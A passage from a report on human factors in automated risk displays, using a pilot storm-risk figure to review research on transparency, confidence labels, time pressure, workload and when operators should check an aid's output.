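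| **Why is the figure high now?** | A line of storms is moving towards the part of the route between 70 and 105 nautical miles ahead. |
| **How sure is the model?** | With the two other wind forecasts available, the figure would be 30% or 46%. |
| **What would change the figure?** | Turning 20 degrees left in the next ten minutes would cut it to 8%. |

Training can cover the first answer, but the other three depend on tonight's storms and have to come from the screen. Each of these three also takes different work to produce. To give the reason, developers have to trace the figure back to its inputs. To estimate the model's uncertainty, they have to vary those inputs or look up how the model has done in similar conditions. To show how a turn would change the risk, they have to run the model again for a route the pilot has not chosen.

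### The three-level transparency model

Researchers usually study such information as transparency, and many design their displays around a scheme from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, wrote it for robots and other software that proposes actions to a person. It has three levels:

- **Level 1:** the system's current state, its goals and the action it proposes.
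- **Level 2:** the reasoning behind that action, including the constraints that the system took into account.
- **Level 3:** the projected outcome, including the likelihood of success or failure and any uncertainty about the projection.

A probability belongs at Level 3, which in this scheme describes how a proposed action is likely to turn out. The storm display proposes no action, so its main content is a Level 3 projection without a Level 1 proposal. The closest thing to Level 1 is the definition of the probability, which specifies the event, time horizon and route. The reason the probability is high is Level 2 information. The model's confidence and the effect of a turn are also Level 3.

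Chen and colleagues suggest that operators who are short of time may not need all three levels, only the proposed action and the projected outcome without the reasoning. They do not expect transparency always to raise trust, because a display that shows a system is unreliable should lower trust in it.

### What reasons do to acceptance and rejection

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports an experiment that tested both reasons and confidence information. In it, 131 undergraduates chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 200 missions. The better vehicle depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it. The importance of each factor varied by mission, and conditions such as rain altered the vehicles' scores. An automated aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. Students had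 25 seconds to accept the recommendation or pick the other vehicle, and then found out whether they and the aid had been right.

For 100 missions, the display showed only how much weight the aid gave each criterion. For the other 100, it also showed which vehicle the aid rated better on each criterion, with bar charts of how it calculated the scores and a symbol for each condition it had included. If the aid left out rain, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not in the chart, so a student who compared the two could catch the error.

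With the fuller display, students were better at telling right advice from wrong, but only because they accepted more of the right recommendations. They did not reject more of the wrong ones, even though the charts contained the evidence against them. Students also made correct decisions faster with the fuller display, reported less workload and trusted the aid more.

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pools six of the group's experiments with this task and reports the same pattern. When given fuller reasons, people accepted correct advice more often and were more inclined to agree in general, but they rejected wrong advice about as often as before. Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) got a worse result in an experiment on managing several uncrewed vehicles. According to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, more transparency led people to reject wrong advice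 less often and made them worse at telling it from correct advice.

A wider meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues (2023) is more favourable. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), it found a large benefit to accuracy and a medium one to speed, but people also depended more on the automation. It pools several kinds of information, including raw data, confidence ratings and instruction in how the algorithm works, so designers cannot tell from its average which of them to add.

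### Why confidence labels can shift caution without improving judgement

In the 2024 experiment, 67 of the 131 students also saw a label on each recommendation, "highly confident" on half and "somewhat confident" on the other half. The students learned in training that these meant 90% and 60%, and the labels were accurate. Overall, the labels made no difference to accuracy, speed, workload or trust.

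When a recommendation was marked "somewhat confident", the students rejected more of the wrong advice, but also more of the right advice. They took longer on these missions and reported a higher workload.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgements, offers an explanation. It distinguishes between how well people tell right advice from wrong (sensitivity) and how readily they agree in general (bias). A "somewhat confident" label means an error is more likely, but it doesn't help anyone find it. A student who sees the label can become more cautious about all advice, whether right or wrong.

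The table shows an invented student whose sensitivity never changes. The aid gives 100 recommendations of each kind.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"Highly confident", label hidden** | 81 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 89 |
| **"Highly confident", label shown** | 85 of 90 | 7 of 10 | 92 |
| **"Somewhat confident", label hidden** | 54 of 60 | 32 of 40 | 86 |
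| **"Somewhat confident", label shown** | 50 of 60 | 35 of 40 | 85 |

The labels raise the number of correct decisions from 175 to 177 out of 200. The gain is real, because the labels show which recommendations are riskier as a group, but an experiment of this size would probably miss it. The null result is therefore good evidence that such labels help little, but weaker evidence that they don't help at all.

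Labels could help more if they prompted people to check the doubtful cases, since checking can raise sensitivity. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft expected students to benefit more from the bar charts when the aid's confidence was only moderate, but found no sign of this. They point out that graded alarms have helped people who had a second task, so the result might differ for a busier operator.

### When confidence information has helped

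Confidence information helped pilots handle icing in a flight simulator. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches with an aid that advised on ice building up on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence, and they had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

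The results probably differ from those of the student experiment because low confidence meant something different in each. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft report that the icing aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and 25% of the time when it was low. A pilot could therefore reject every low-confidence recommendation without checking it and be right 75% of the time. Some pilots did roughly this, so they also rejected the low-confidence advice that was right. In the vehicle task, the same strategy would have been wrong 60% of the time.

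Confidence information is most useful when it can change the decision by itself. If the operator should do the same thing whether confidence is high or low, a confidence label mainly adds hesitation.

Changing a label's format doesn't seem to help if the label fails this test. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (2017), Bartlett and McCarley asked people whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots, with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. People did better with the aid than without it, but much worse than if they had ideally combined its judgement with their own. They did about as well when the aid gave a plain answer as when it gave a numerical rating of how strong the evidence was. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (2019), Bartlett and McCarley tried likelihood ratios, such as 39:1, and percentages, but neither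 improved how people used the aid.

### Confidence in a figure that is already a probability

Adding a confidence label to a risk probability can also confuse operators, because the probability already expresses uncertainty. In a storm forecast, "37%, somewhat confident" expresses uncertainty about both the storm and the 37% estimate. A pilot might understandably but mistakenly respond to the label by lowering the estimate to 25%.

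Uncertainty about the probability hardly matters for a decision the pilot has to make now. Suppose the true chance of meeting a storm is equally likely to be 30% or 44%. The overall chance is then 37%, the same as if it were known to be exactly 37%, and a pilot with an action threshold of 20% should divert.

The range becomes useful when the pilot can wait. Suppose the true chance is equally likely to be 10% or 34%, so the display shows 22%, and the next radar image will show which is correct. A pilot who could still turn safely after that image might do better to wait for it, because the figure may then fall below the threshold. The pilot could see this possibility only if the display showed a range next to the 22%.

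A warning about a known fault should be treated differently. In the invented accuracy check described earlier, routes with an average stated risk of 20% had hazardous weather 50% of the time on evenings when new storms were forming. Because the threshold is close to the stated risk, a warning that the figure is too low could change many decisions, as low confidence did for the icing aid. The developers should correct the figure if they can. Until then, "New storms forming: true risk probably higher" is much more useful than "low confidence" because it gives the direction of the error.

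### Tests with professional crews

Students may use reasons differently than experienced operators do. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, ran three studies with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. In the first two, displays showed what the automatic controllers and protections for individual parts of the plant were doing, and the crews performed better. In the third, automation carried out whole procedures and separate displays showed its activity, but the crews did not perform better. A risk probability does not control equipment, so designers cannot assume that either result applies to explanations of it.

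Reasons can also take time to absorb. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (2024), van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues showed 34 ship navigators the output of a collision and grounding avoidance system in 16 traffic situations. Four versions of the display showed different amounts of information about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. The navigators understood the situation better when the display showed more of this information, and their workload did not rise. But they took longer to understand what the system had decided and planned when the display included its reasoning.

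NASA's work on emergency landings is most similar to the storm display, because the pilots saw a probability. NASA's Emergency Landing Planner software recommends where to land when a flight has to divert. In an earlier simulator trial, many pilots preferred long runways to shorter ones with better weather, and those who made poor choices of this kind tended to crash. The researchers thought the pilots might have chosen differently if they had seen the risk.

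Ho, Koltai and Johnson (2014), in *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust*, then showed 12 airline pilots six diversion scenarios on slides, with no time limit. The pilots ranked the possible diversions from best to worst. Each pilot used three versions of the display:

- **Control** gave the weather, the runway, the type of approach, the distance, the airport's facilities and a map of the flight path.
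- **Value** added one sentence with a probability, such as a 34% chance of completing the approach and landing under current conditions, coloured by how good it was.
- **Logic** added a rating and a short reason for each of the three stages (en route, approach and runway), such as a crosswind too strong for a safe landing.

The researchers had to explain in training that the probability referred to landing at the first attempt, so 34% did not mean a 66% chance of crashing.

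In three of the scenarios, the pilots had information that the planner lacked, such as a passenger's serious illness, so the planner's ranking deserved less weight. The table shows how closely the pilots' rankings matched the planner's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Display | Planner had the same information | Planner lacked something important |
|---|---|---|
| **Control** | 0.50 | 0.20 |
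| **Value** | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| **Logic** | 0.75 | 0.42 |

When the display showed the probability, pilots agreed with the planner more often if it was well informed but not if it wasn't, which is the pattern expected with appropriate trust. When the display also gave reasons, pilots agreed more often in cases where they had grounds to disagree. Ho and colleagues suspect the reasons may have been too convincing. With only 12 pilots, these differences in agreement were not statistically significant, and the scenarios may explain some of them. All 12 pilots preferred the version with reasons, and they trusted the planner significantly more with it than with the control version.

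*Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement* (2016), a follow-up by Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, measured what pilots did as well as what they thought. Twelve airline pilots at a simulated ground station had to find landing sites for six aircraft at a time, under time pressure, with the same three kinds of display available. The best site had at least an 80% chance of a successful landing for half of the aircraft, but only a 40% to 65% chance for the rest.

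| Display | Looked at other sites, good chance of success | Looked at other sites, poor chance |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation only** | 74% | 73% |
| **With probability** | 38% | 76% |
| **With probability and reasons** | 37% | 78% |

When the pilots saw the probability, they concentrated their searching on the difficult cases instead of searching just as much for the easy ones. They also checked the weather report or approach chart behind the recommendation less often, in 28% to 44% of cases, compared with 62% to 65% without the probability. Adding the reasons made almost no further difference to either behavior.

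This experiment provides the best evidence that a probability can direct a busy operator's attention. But the planner always recommended the site it calculated to be best, so the experiment could not show whether pilots who checked less would have missed a bad recommendation.

### How lists of factors mislead

The most common way to explain a single risk estimate is to list the inputs that raised or lowered it. In *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers*, Zewe (2021) describes a display of this kind that researchers from MIT and elsewhere built for call screeners in a Colorado child welfare department. The screeners spend about ten minutes on each report of abuse or neglect, deciding whether to investigate it. A model gives them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child will be removed from home within two years.

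The screeners cared more about which factors had affected a score than about how the model computed it. More than 90% of them said a bar chart of the factors was useful. They disliked a screen that compared the case with similar past ones, because they worried that it would lead to decisions based on those cases. The researchers had not yet measured whether the charts improved decisions.

The charts also confused the screeners, who found many of the model's more than 100 factors hard to understand. Even when a factor is clear, its effect on the score can seem wrong. For example, three earlier referrals for abuse may lower a child's score because the average child in the database has had more. A screener who sees that bar on the chart might stop trusting a model that is working correctly.

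The same thing could easily happen with storms. Suppose the average route in the records has a 15% risk and the pilot's has 37%. The display might divide the difference of 22 percentage points as follows:

| Factor | Effect on the figure |
|---|---|
| **Storm line close to the route** | +20 points |
| **Wind blowing the storms towards the route** | +7 points |
| **Growth of the storms in the past half hour** | −5 points |

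The storms in the last row are growing, but they look as if they are shrinking because the model compares them with the storms in its records, most of which grew faster. The first row could also be misread, because moving away from the storm line would not necessarily take 20 points off the risk. A turn changes several inputs at once, so only a new run of the model can give the risk on the new route.

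A plain sentence about where the storms are and where they are going avoids both mistakes. If the display lists factors, it should include the comparison ("growing more slowly than most storms") and leave out any that operators cannot interpret. Zewe notes that people give more weight to what they read most recently, so designers should also order the factors carefully.

### Letting operators choose how much to see

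Showing reasons only to operators who ask for them can limit the clutter. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in 2025 with the vehicle task, using an aid that was right 80% of the time. In some missions the students got a fixed display, and in others they could choose the fuller version. The researchers expected people who had asked for reasons to study them more closely.

In the first experiment, 73 students chose the fuller display on 39% of missions. In the second, 88 students chose it on 43%. Students in the first experiment chose it more often for missions they had rated as difficult, but not for missions where a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. Having the choice did not make students more accurate than either fixed display did. The fuller display did not significantly improve overall accuracy in these experiments even when it was fixed, so letting students choose when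 to see it had little benefit to build on.

Across the two experiments, 33 of the 161 students never chose the fuller display. A second page is therefore reasonable for details, but not for anything that could change the decision.

### What carries over from recommendations to probabilities

In nearly all of these experiments, participants were given an explanation of a recommendation, whereas an operator given a risk figure still has to decide what to do. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested how much this difference matters. Their 142 students did the vehicle task both with and without a recommendation. Some also saw the aid's scores for each vehicle, some saw the scores and how the aid had calculated them, and the rest saw neither.

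The extra information improved students' choices when it came with a recommendation. It did not significantly improve them without one, although students then inspected the information slightly more carefully and reported more workload. The two effects did not differ significantly from each other, so this is only weak evidence that explanations will help less with a bare probability than with a recommendation.

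An agreed action threshold may make a risk probability easier to act on. If the airline has told its pilots to divert above 20%, a displayed risk of 37% amounts to a recommendation, and the pilot can use the reasons to decide whether to override it. Without a threshold, the pilot has to interpret the reasons and work out what action they call for. None of the experiments cited here tested this.

Showing the model's inputs would probably help pilots too. A pilot who can see which storms the model has counted may notice that one is missing, just as a student could notice the missing rain symbol. But the students did not reject more of the wrong advice, which suggests that the display should point out such gaps where the software can detect them. The danger of persuasion probably applies to pilots too, so a good reason for a high risk figure would make the figure harder to doubt when it is exaggerated.

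The scoring does not work for probabilities, because nobody can mark a single 37% right or wrong as they can a recommendation. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) examines forecasts instead. In two experiments, 208 and 163 people decided whether to close a school because of predicted snow, with or without the raw data behind the prediction. Both the forecast's reliability and the raw data affected how people used it.

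Pictures might work better than written reasons. Chen and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Bass and colleagues of automated air traffic control, in which the display showed the uncertainty in an aircraft's speed and heading as limits drawn around its position. This worked better than showing a probability, with or without the logic behind it. The storm display could similarly show how far the storm line might have moved by the time the aircraft arrives.

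### What to show first

No experiment has compared all of these kinds of information for a risk figure, so the order below is a judgement based on the evidence above.

1. **The figure, with its event and time horizon.** In the NASA follow-up, the probability accounted for almost all of the change in what pilots checked.
2. **A warning when a known fault affects the figure.** It can reverse the decision, and it takes up no space the rest of the time.
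3. **What would change the figure.** When the chance of success was poor, the NASA pilots looked for other options about three-quarters of the time, so the display should offer one.
4. **The main reason, in a sentence.** Pilots like having it, and it helps them to check the figure against what they can see. But it may take time to read, and it can persuade them when it shouldn't.
5. **Ranges, factors and input data.** These help an operator who has time to investigate.

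| Room on the display | What the pilot sees |
|---|---|
| **One line** | 37% chance of coming within 20 NM of a storm in the next 45 min. Radar 15 min old. |
| **Three lines** | The line above, then "Turn 20° left by 20:10: 8%", then "Storm line moving towards route, 70 to 105 NM ahead". |
| **Second page** | A map of the storms that the model has counted, the figures for other routes, the range from different wind forecasts, and how often similar figures have been right. |

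When new storms are forming, the warning should replace the reason on the three-line display. The one-line display has no room for both the figure and the warning, so it should drop the figure and show "New storms forming: no reliable figure" if the fault is serious enough to change what pilots should do.

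## Designing for time pressure and high workload

A pilot with ten quiet minutes can compare a 37% storm risk with the radar map and ask a controller what other aircraft are reporting. But a pilot who is also dealing with a fuel problem and a busy radio will probably glance at the number and do whatever takes the least effort. That could mean acting on the number or ignoring it, depending on which the designers and the airline have made easier.

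### How load changes reliance

Time pressure and high workload probably affect reliance through the same sequence:

1. **Operators look at fewer things.** A pilot who would normally read the figure, the age of the radar data and the map may read only the figure.
2. **Checking costs more.** The time for a check has to come from another task. The experiment in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) worked like this. People had five minutes to deal with 30 distorted images, each with an AI's label and confidence level. They could accept the label, or go to another screen and choose among 16 options themselves. Anyone who spent 20 seconds on one image had less time for the rest.
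3. **The quickest available answer wins.** *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) explains that emergency medicine providers often use heuristics, simple rules for deciding with incomplete information, because they have little time, poor access to information and many decisions to make.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* summarises theories of supervisory monitoring, which hold that people attend to information when they expect it to be worth the effort. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*. Participants chose uncrewed vehicles for missions with an aid that was sometimes wrong, and they could accept a financial penalty to check its advice with a calculator. When a wrong decision would cost them more, they checked more often and rejected more of the wrong advice, but they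 also reported a higher workload. Displaying more of the aid's reasoning led participants to check less but did not make their decisions more accurate. Some may have treated the explanation as a substitute for checking.

Higher stakes do not always have this effect. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more to lose took longer to decide but, if anything, deferred to wrong AI advice more often. Across the experiment, when people took longer to decide, they rejected more of both the wrong and the right advice. The calculator may explain the difference between the two studies, because it gave people a reliable way to improve their answers with extra effort. If so, giving operators more time will help most when they have something useful to check.

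### When load produces over-reliance and when it produces neglect

Busy operators tend to over-rely on a risk probability when acting on it is the quickest response, and to neglect it when something else is quicker.

| What the busy operator has | Quickest response | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| An alarm with one agreed action | Take the action | Misuse, if the alarm is wrong |
| A low figure, such as 3%, that fits the current plan | Carry on | Misuse, if the figure is too low |
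| A figure of 37% and no action threshold | Carry on, because working out what 37% calls for takes time | Disuse |
| A figure that arrives after the operator has decided | Keep to the decision | Disuse |
| A figure on a page that the operator has to open | Do without it | Disuse |

Most of this table is inference, but *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* describes two experiments that bear on when to give advice. In one, people made an initial decision and then saw an AI's recommendation. They were less likely to change their minds and accept it when they had less time. The other experiment compared showing the recommendation before people made their own decisions with showing it afterward. Under time pressure, people who saw the recommendation first were faster and about as accurate. A busy operator should therefore see the probability before settling on a plan.

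How extreme a probability is may also affect how operators use it. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) found that the odds of people relying on an AI were about 3.4 times as high when it displayed high confidence as when it displayed low confidence, and that people reported less mental effort with high confidence. The study tested confidence in advice rather than the probability of an event, but a storm risk of 2% or 95% may likewise be easier to act on than one of 37%. If so, a busy pilot is least likely to question the extreme figures. That is more dangerous when the figure is wrongly low, because the pilot may fly into a storm rather than just waste fuel avoiding one.

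### When a check is worth making

Skipping a check can be the right choice. Suppose a figure misleads the pilot 1 time in 20, a check catches 80% of these errors, and an uncaught error causes 100 units of harm. A figure "misleads" here if it is wrong by enough to change the decision. If the action threshold is 20%, a displayed 12% is misleading when an accurate model would have given 40%, whether or not that particular flight meets a storm.

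The average value of a check is the chance of an error, multiplied by the share of errors that the check catches and the cost of an uncaught error:

Value of a check = *e* × *d* × *L* = 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4

The loss from checking depends on what else the pilot has to do. Looking closely at the radar map might mean a loss of 3 units on a quiet leg and 8 when it makes the pilot miss a radio call.

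| Situation | Chance that the figure misleads | Value of a check | Cost of a check | Worth making? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Quiet** | 1 in 20 | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| **Busy** | 1 in 20 | 4 | 8 | No |
| **Busy, with new storms forming** | 1 in 5 | 16 | 8 | Yes |

A pilot who stops checking when busy is behaving sensibly, as long as errors stay rare. The danger is that the pilot will still not check after the error rate has risen to 1 in 5. Pilots know when they are busy, but they may not be able to tell that the model has become less reliable. Beyond the figure itself, a busy operator most needs to know when errors are more likely.

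The benefit of that knowledge becomes clear over many decisions. Suppose 5 of every 100 figures are misleading, and 4 of those 5 are among the 20 produced while new storms are forming. The table adds the effort of checking to the harm from the errors that remain.

| What the pilot checks | Total cost when quiet | Total cost when busy |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 500 | 500 |
| **All 100 figures** | 400 | 900 |
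| **20 figures at random** | 480 | 580 |
| **The 20 figures with new storms forming** | 240 | 340 |

Checking everything is the worst policy for a busy pilot, so telling pilots to "always verify the figure" would do harm if they obeyed. Checking only the weak cases is the best policy in both columns. To follow it, pilots need a display, or at least a briefing, that identifies those cases.

The calculation assumes that a busy pilot checks as well as one with a light workload. If a hurried look at the map catches only 40% of errors, a check when new storms are forming is worth 8 units, which only equals the burden it puts on the pilot. A check can also lead the pilot to reject a good figure, which lowers its value further. Designers can reduce the burden by making checks easier. If one touch brings up a map of the storms the model counted, and this cuts the burden of a check from 8 units to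 3, even routine checks become worthwhile on a busy leg.

### What time pressure did in experiments

The 2009 drone experiment by Rice, Keller and colleagues fits this account, since people under time pressure depended more on the aid, whether or not it was reliable. Rice and colleagues also reported greater dependence in an earlier paper, *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008).

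*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) studied 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they did the same task with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, a 10-second countdown ran for half of the images.

Rosbach and colleagues measured how far the AI moved each person's estimate. The usual formula for this weight is:

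*w* = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*)

*I* is the person's initial estimate, *A* is the AI's and *F* is the person's final one. Someone who first said 20%, then saw 40% from the AI and settled on 30% gave the AI a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a variant of the formula that always gives a value between 0 and 1. The average weight rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. This is a small change. When the two estimates are 20 percentage points apart, it moves the final answer about one percentage point closer to the AI's.

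| | No countdown | 10-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| **Average error, working alone** | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| **Average error, with the AI** | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| **Weight given to the AI** | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| **Correct judgements that a wrong AI estimate overturned** | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| **Average error in those 19 cases** | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

The countdown lowered people's accuracy by 1.7 points when they worked alone and by only 0.5 points when they had the AI. This is consistent with busy people benefiting most from help, as Parmar and Thomas argued for risk figures. But the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant, so it could easily be due to chance. Everyone also worked alone first, so some of the improvement with the AI may have come from practice.

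The last two rows of the table use a threshold of 25% because one DNA test needs a sample with at least that proportion of tumour cells. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. The countdown did not increase how often people changed a correct estimate to an incorrect one after seeing the AI's advice, but when they did, their errors were larger under the countdown. Both results are uncertain because there were only 19 cases in each condition.

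A pilot who compares a 37% storm risk with a 20% threshold is doing something similar, so it matters whether people in the study were right to switch sides of the 25% line. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, people switched to the AI's side, correctly in 29 cases and wrongly in 38. The AI reduced the average error, but these switches did slightly more harm than good. An organisation that tests a risk figure under time pressure should count wrong decisions at the threshold as well as measure the average error.

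Experience affected the weight people gave the AI about as much as the countdown did. Rosbach and colleagues grouped people by years in the field (under 5, 5 to 10, 10 to 15 and over 15), and each step up lowered that weight by about 0.06. They also point out that pathologists usually feel time pressure because they have many cases to get through, and seldom because a single case has a time limit. The shared time limit in *When Thinking Pays Off* is closer to that kind of work.

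### Whether explanations protect busy operators

Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, asked whether a fuller explanation could make up for a lack of time. Their 2024 experiment used the vehicle task described earlier, with either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision. People used the aid more accurately when its display gave more of the reasoning, and they trusted it more. But the shorter limit still made them less accurate, and the fuller display did not reduce that harm. These invented percentages of correct decisions show the pattern:

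| | 25 seconds | 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| **Little explanation** | 80% | 72% |
| **Fuller explanation** | 85% | 77% |

The explanation adds five points at either time limit, and the shorter limit subtracts eight points with either display. The right-hand column alone is enough to conclude that explanations help people under time pressure, but using that result to justify giving operators less time would be a mistake.

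Extra tasks seem to have a similar effect. In a 2023 experiment by the same research group, people did the vehicle task while handling other work that the aid did not help with. The other work harmed their decisions, and Tatasciore and colleagues report that a fuller explanation did not remove this harm. In both experiments, as in the group's others, the fuller explanation mainly helped people accept correct advice and did less to protect them from wrong advice.

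### Why the results conflict

Other studies support the idea that load increases reliance. Biros, Daly and Gunsch (2004), cited by Pearson (2016), found that people relied more on automation when their workload was higher. Rastogi and colleagues (2022), cited by Rosbach and colleagues, found that people predicting students' performance with an AI were less able to depart from the AI's answer when time was short.

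Rosbach and colleagues also cite contrary evidence. Rieger and Manzey (2022) found that people relied less on automation when time was critical. Zong and Guo (2022) found that time pressure did not significantly change how strongly a starting number influenced consumers' price judgements. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the effect of time pressure depends on the task or the setting.

The studies' results may differ partly because the quickest answer differs between tasks, though this is a guess. In the pathology study, the AI's number was on the screen from the start and agreeing with it took no work. Where people have already made up their minds, or can see the answer at a glance, time pressure could easily push them towards their own answer instead. Because the results differ, an organisation can't assume that busy operators will over-rely on a figure, and needs to watch them use it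 to find out.

None of these experiments varied time pressure or workload for people using a risk figure. The NASA follow-up by Sadler and colleagues came closest, but every pilot in it was under time pressure, so it can't show whether time pressure made the probability more helpful.

### Preparing before the busy period

Operators can learn how the risk figure works during quiet periods and use that knowledge when they are busy. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports a test of this kind of advance explanation, in which people had to avoid collisions in a simplified ship-navigation task with the help of an imperfect aid. People followed the aid's advice more and performed better when the instructions before the task explained which features of the situation the aid considered. The benefit may also hold under a heavy workload, because the operator no longer has to read anything, but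 this is an inference rather than an experimental result.

Some of what operators need to know changes from day to day, so training alone can't cover it. For the storm display, a forecaster could add two sentences to the briefing before take-off:

> New storms are likely east of the river after 20:00. The storm figure will probably be too low there, so a low number is not reliable.

Agreeing actions in advance also moves work out of the busy period. With an action threshold, the pilot no longer has to decide what 37% calls for, and the figure itself becomes the quickest answer. None of the experiments here tested this, so it rests on the argument about quick answers and on the SafeOPS controllers' preference for an alert that they could act on at once. It also has a drawback, because making the figure easier to follow makes it easier to follow when it is wrong. The agreed actions should therefore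 cover the conditions in which the model is weak:

| What the display shows | Agreed action |
|---|---|
| Under 20%, no warning | Continue, and look again at the next update |
| 20% or more, no warning | Divert |
| Any figure with "New storms forming" | Ask the controller for the latest weather. If there is no answer within two minutes, divert |

The last row gives the pilot a check to make and a safe default if there is no time to make it. The two-minute limit is only an example, and the right limit depends on how soon the aircraft has to turn. An airline would also have to work out how many extra diversions the default would cause.

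### What to leave on the live display

For a busy operator, the display should probably show the risk probability, the event and time horizon it applies to, and one warning sign when the model is operating in conditions it handles badly. Everything else can go on a second page.

The evidence for such a sparse display is mixed. In the NASA follow-up, adding reasons to the probability gave almost no further benefit, and the ship navigators in the study by van de Merwe and colleagues took longer to understand what the system had decided when the display included its reasoning. In Tatasciore and Loft's experiment, however, people did better with more information even when they had 12 seconds. But those people had nothing else to do, and the information explained a recommendation that they only had to accept or reject. A pilot who sees only a probability while handling a busy radio has less attention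 to spare and more steps to complete. The recommendation to use a sparse display is therefore an inference, and a designer who has access to real operators should test the display against a version with one line of reasons.

The warning sign has somewhat better support. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Gegoff et al., 2023) describes an experiment in which people knew before each set of missions how reliable the aid would be. A fuller explanation helped them reject more of the aid's wrong advice when they knew it was less reliable, but not when they knew it was highly reliable, perhaps because they then did not look at the explanation closely. This suggests that people look for errors when they have reason to expect them. However, the experiment did not vary workload, and the reliability information came before each set of missions rather than case by case.

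Like the confidence display in the icing study, a warning sign should mark a large change in the error rate. In the worked example, errors were 16 times as common when new storms were forming as at other times, and a check was well worth making. If the developers widened the warning to cover 40 figures in every 100, and it still caught the same 4 errors, the error rate under the warning would fall to 1 in 10. A check would then be worth 8 units, no more than a busy pilot loses by making it, so the warning would no longer give the pilot a reason to check.

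The sign should also depend on something the software can detect reliably. For storms, that could be cloud growth on satellite images. In a hospital, it can be as simple as the patient's date of birth. The sepsis score that Tuttle and colleagues evaluated missed most cases among patients under 34, so a ward display could print "Often misses sepsis under age 34" beside any low score for a patient under that age. The nurse would then know that the low score is a poor reason to skip an extra set of readings.

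### Taking other tasks away

If explanations can't make up for a lack of time or for competing tasks, the remaining option is to reduce the load. Tatasciore and Loft's participants were more accurate with 25 seconds than with 12, which is direct evidence that more time helps people use an aid. A longer time horizon or an earlier alert can often give operators that time, if the earlier probability is accurate enough. Operators can also hand a task to someone else. For example, a second pilot can take over the radio when the storm probability passes the threshold, and a colleague can cover a nurse's other patients.

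Automation can also take over tasks, but the handover itself needs attention. *Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-Automated Human–Machine System Performance* (2013) describes "hand-over" costs that arise when people give up or resume manual control. If an operator has to work out which tasks the automation is doing when a risk figure jumps, the automation may take up more attention than it saves.

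*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), a US Army study, examined how such handovers should happen. Twenty-four Army aviators did four tasks at once on a desktop simulator: watching warning lights, tuning radios, keeping a moving circle on a target and balancing fuel between tanks. The software estimated their workload from the tasks running at the time. When the estimate passed an upper limit, the software offered to take over a task in some sessions and took it over without asking in others. In half the sessions, an extra panel showed the workload estimate and the limits, and gave the aviators some control over how the software made decisions.

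| | Software took the task | Aviator decided |
|---|---|---|
| **Understanding of the situation (0 to 1), without the panel** | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| **Understanding of the situation (0 to 1), with the panel** | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| **Looking time on the fuel task while it was automated, without the panel** | 18% | 12% |
| **Looking time on the fuel task while it was automated, with the panel** | 33% | 14% |

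Aviators understood the situation better when they decided on the handover themselves, and they spent less time watching a task the software was already doing. They were somewhat worse at reporting the immediate state of the displays, such as which lights were on. They rated their workload about the same either way. The study had no sessions without automation, so it can't show how much workload the handovers removed. The results support letting operators agree to a handover, at least when they are well enough and have time to respond.

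The panel is harder to judge. Vogl and colleagues conclude that it raised workload and harmed multitasking and monitoring, and they recommend hiding such information during demanding flying. But the aviators' average workload rating was about 61 out of 100 both with the panel and without it. The averages in the report also contradict part of the conclusion:

| | Without the panel | With the panel |
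|---|---|---|
| **Multitasking efficiency** | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| **Score for monitoring the lights** | 65 | 67 |
| **Anticipating what would happen next (0 to 1)** | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| **Understanding of the situation (0 to 1)** | 0.78 | 0.70 |

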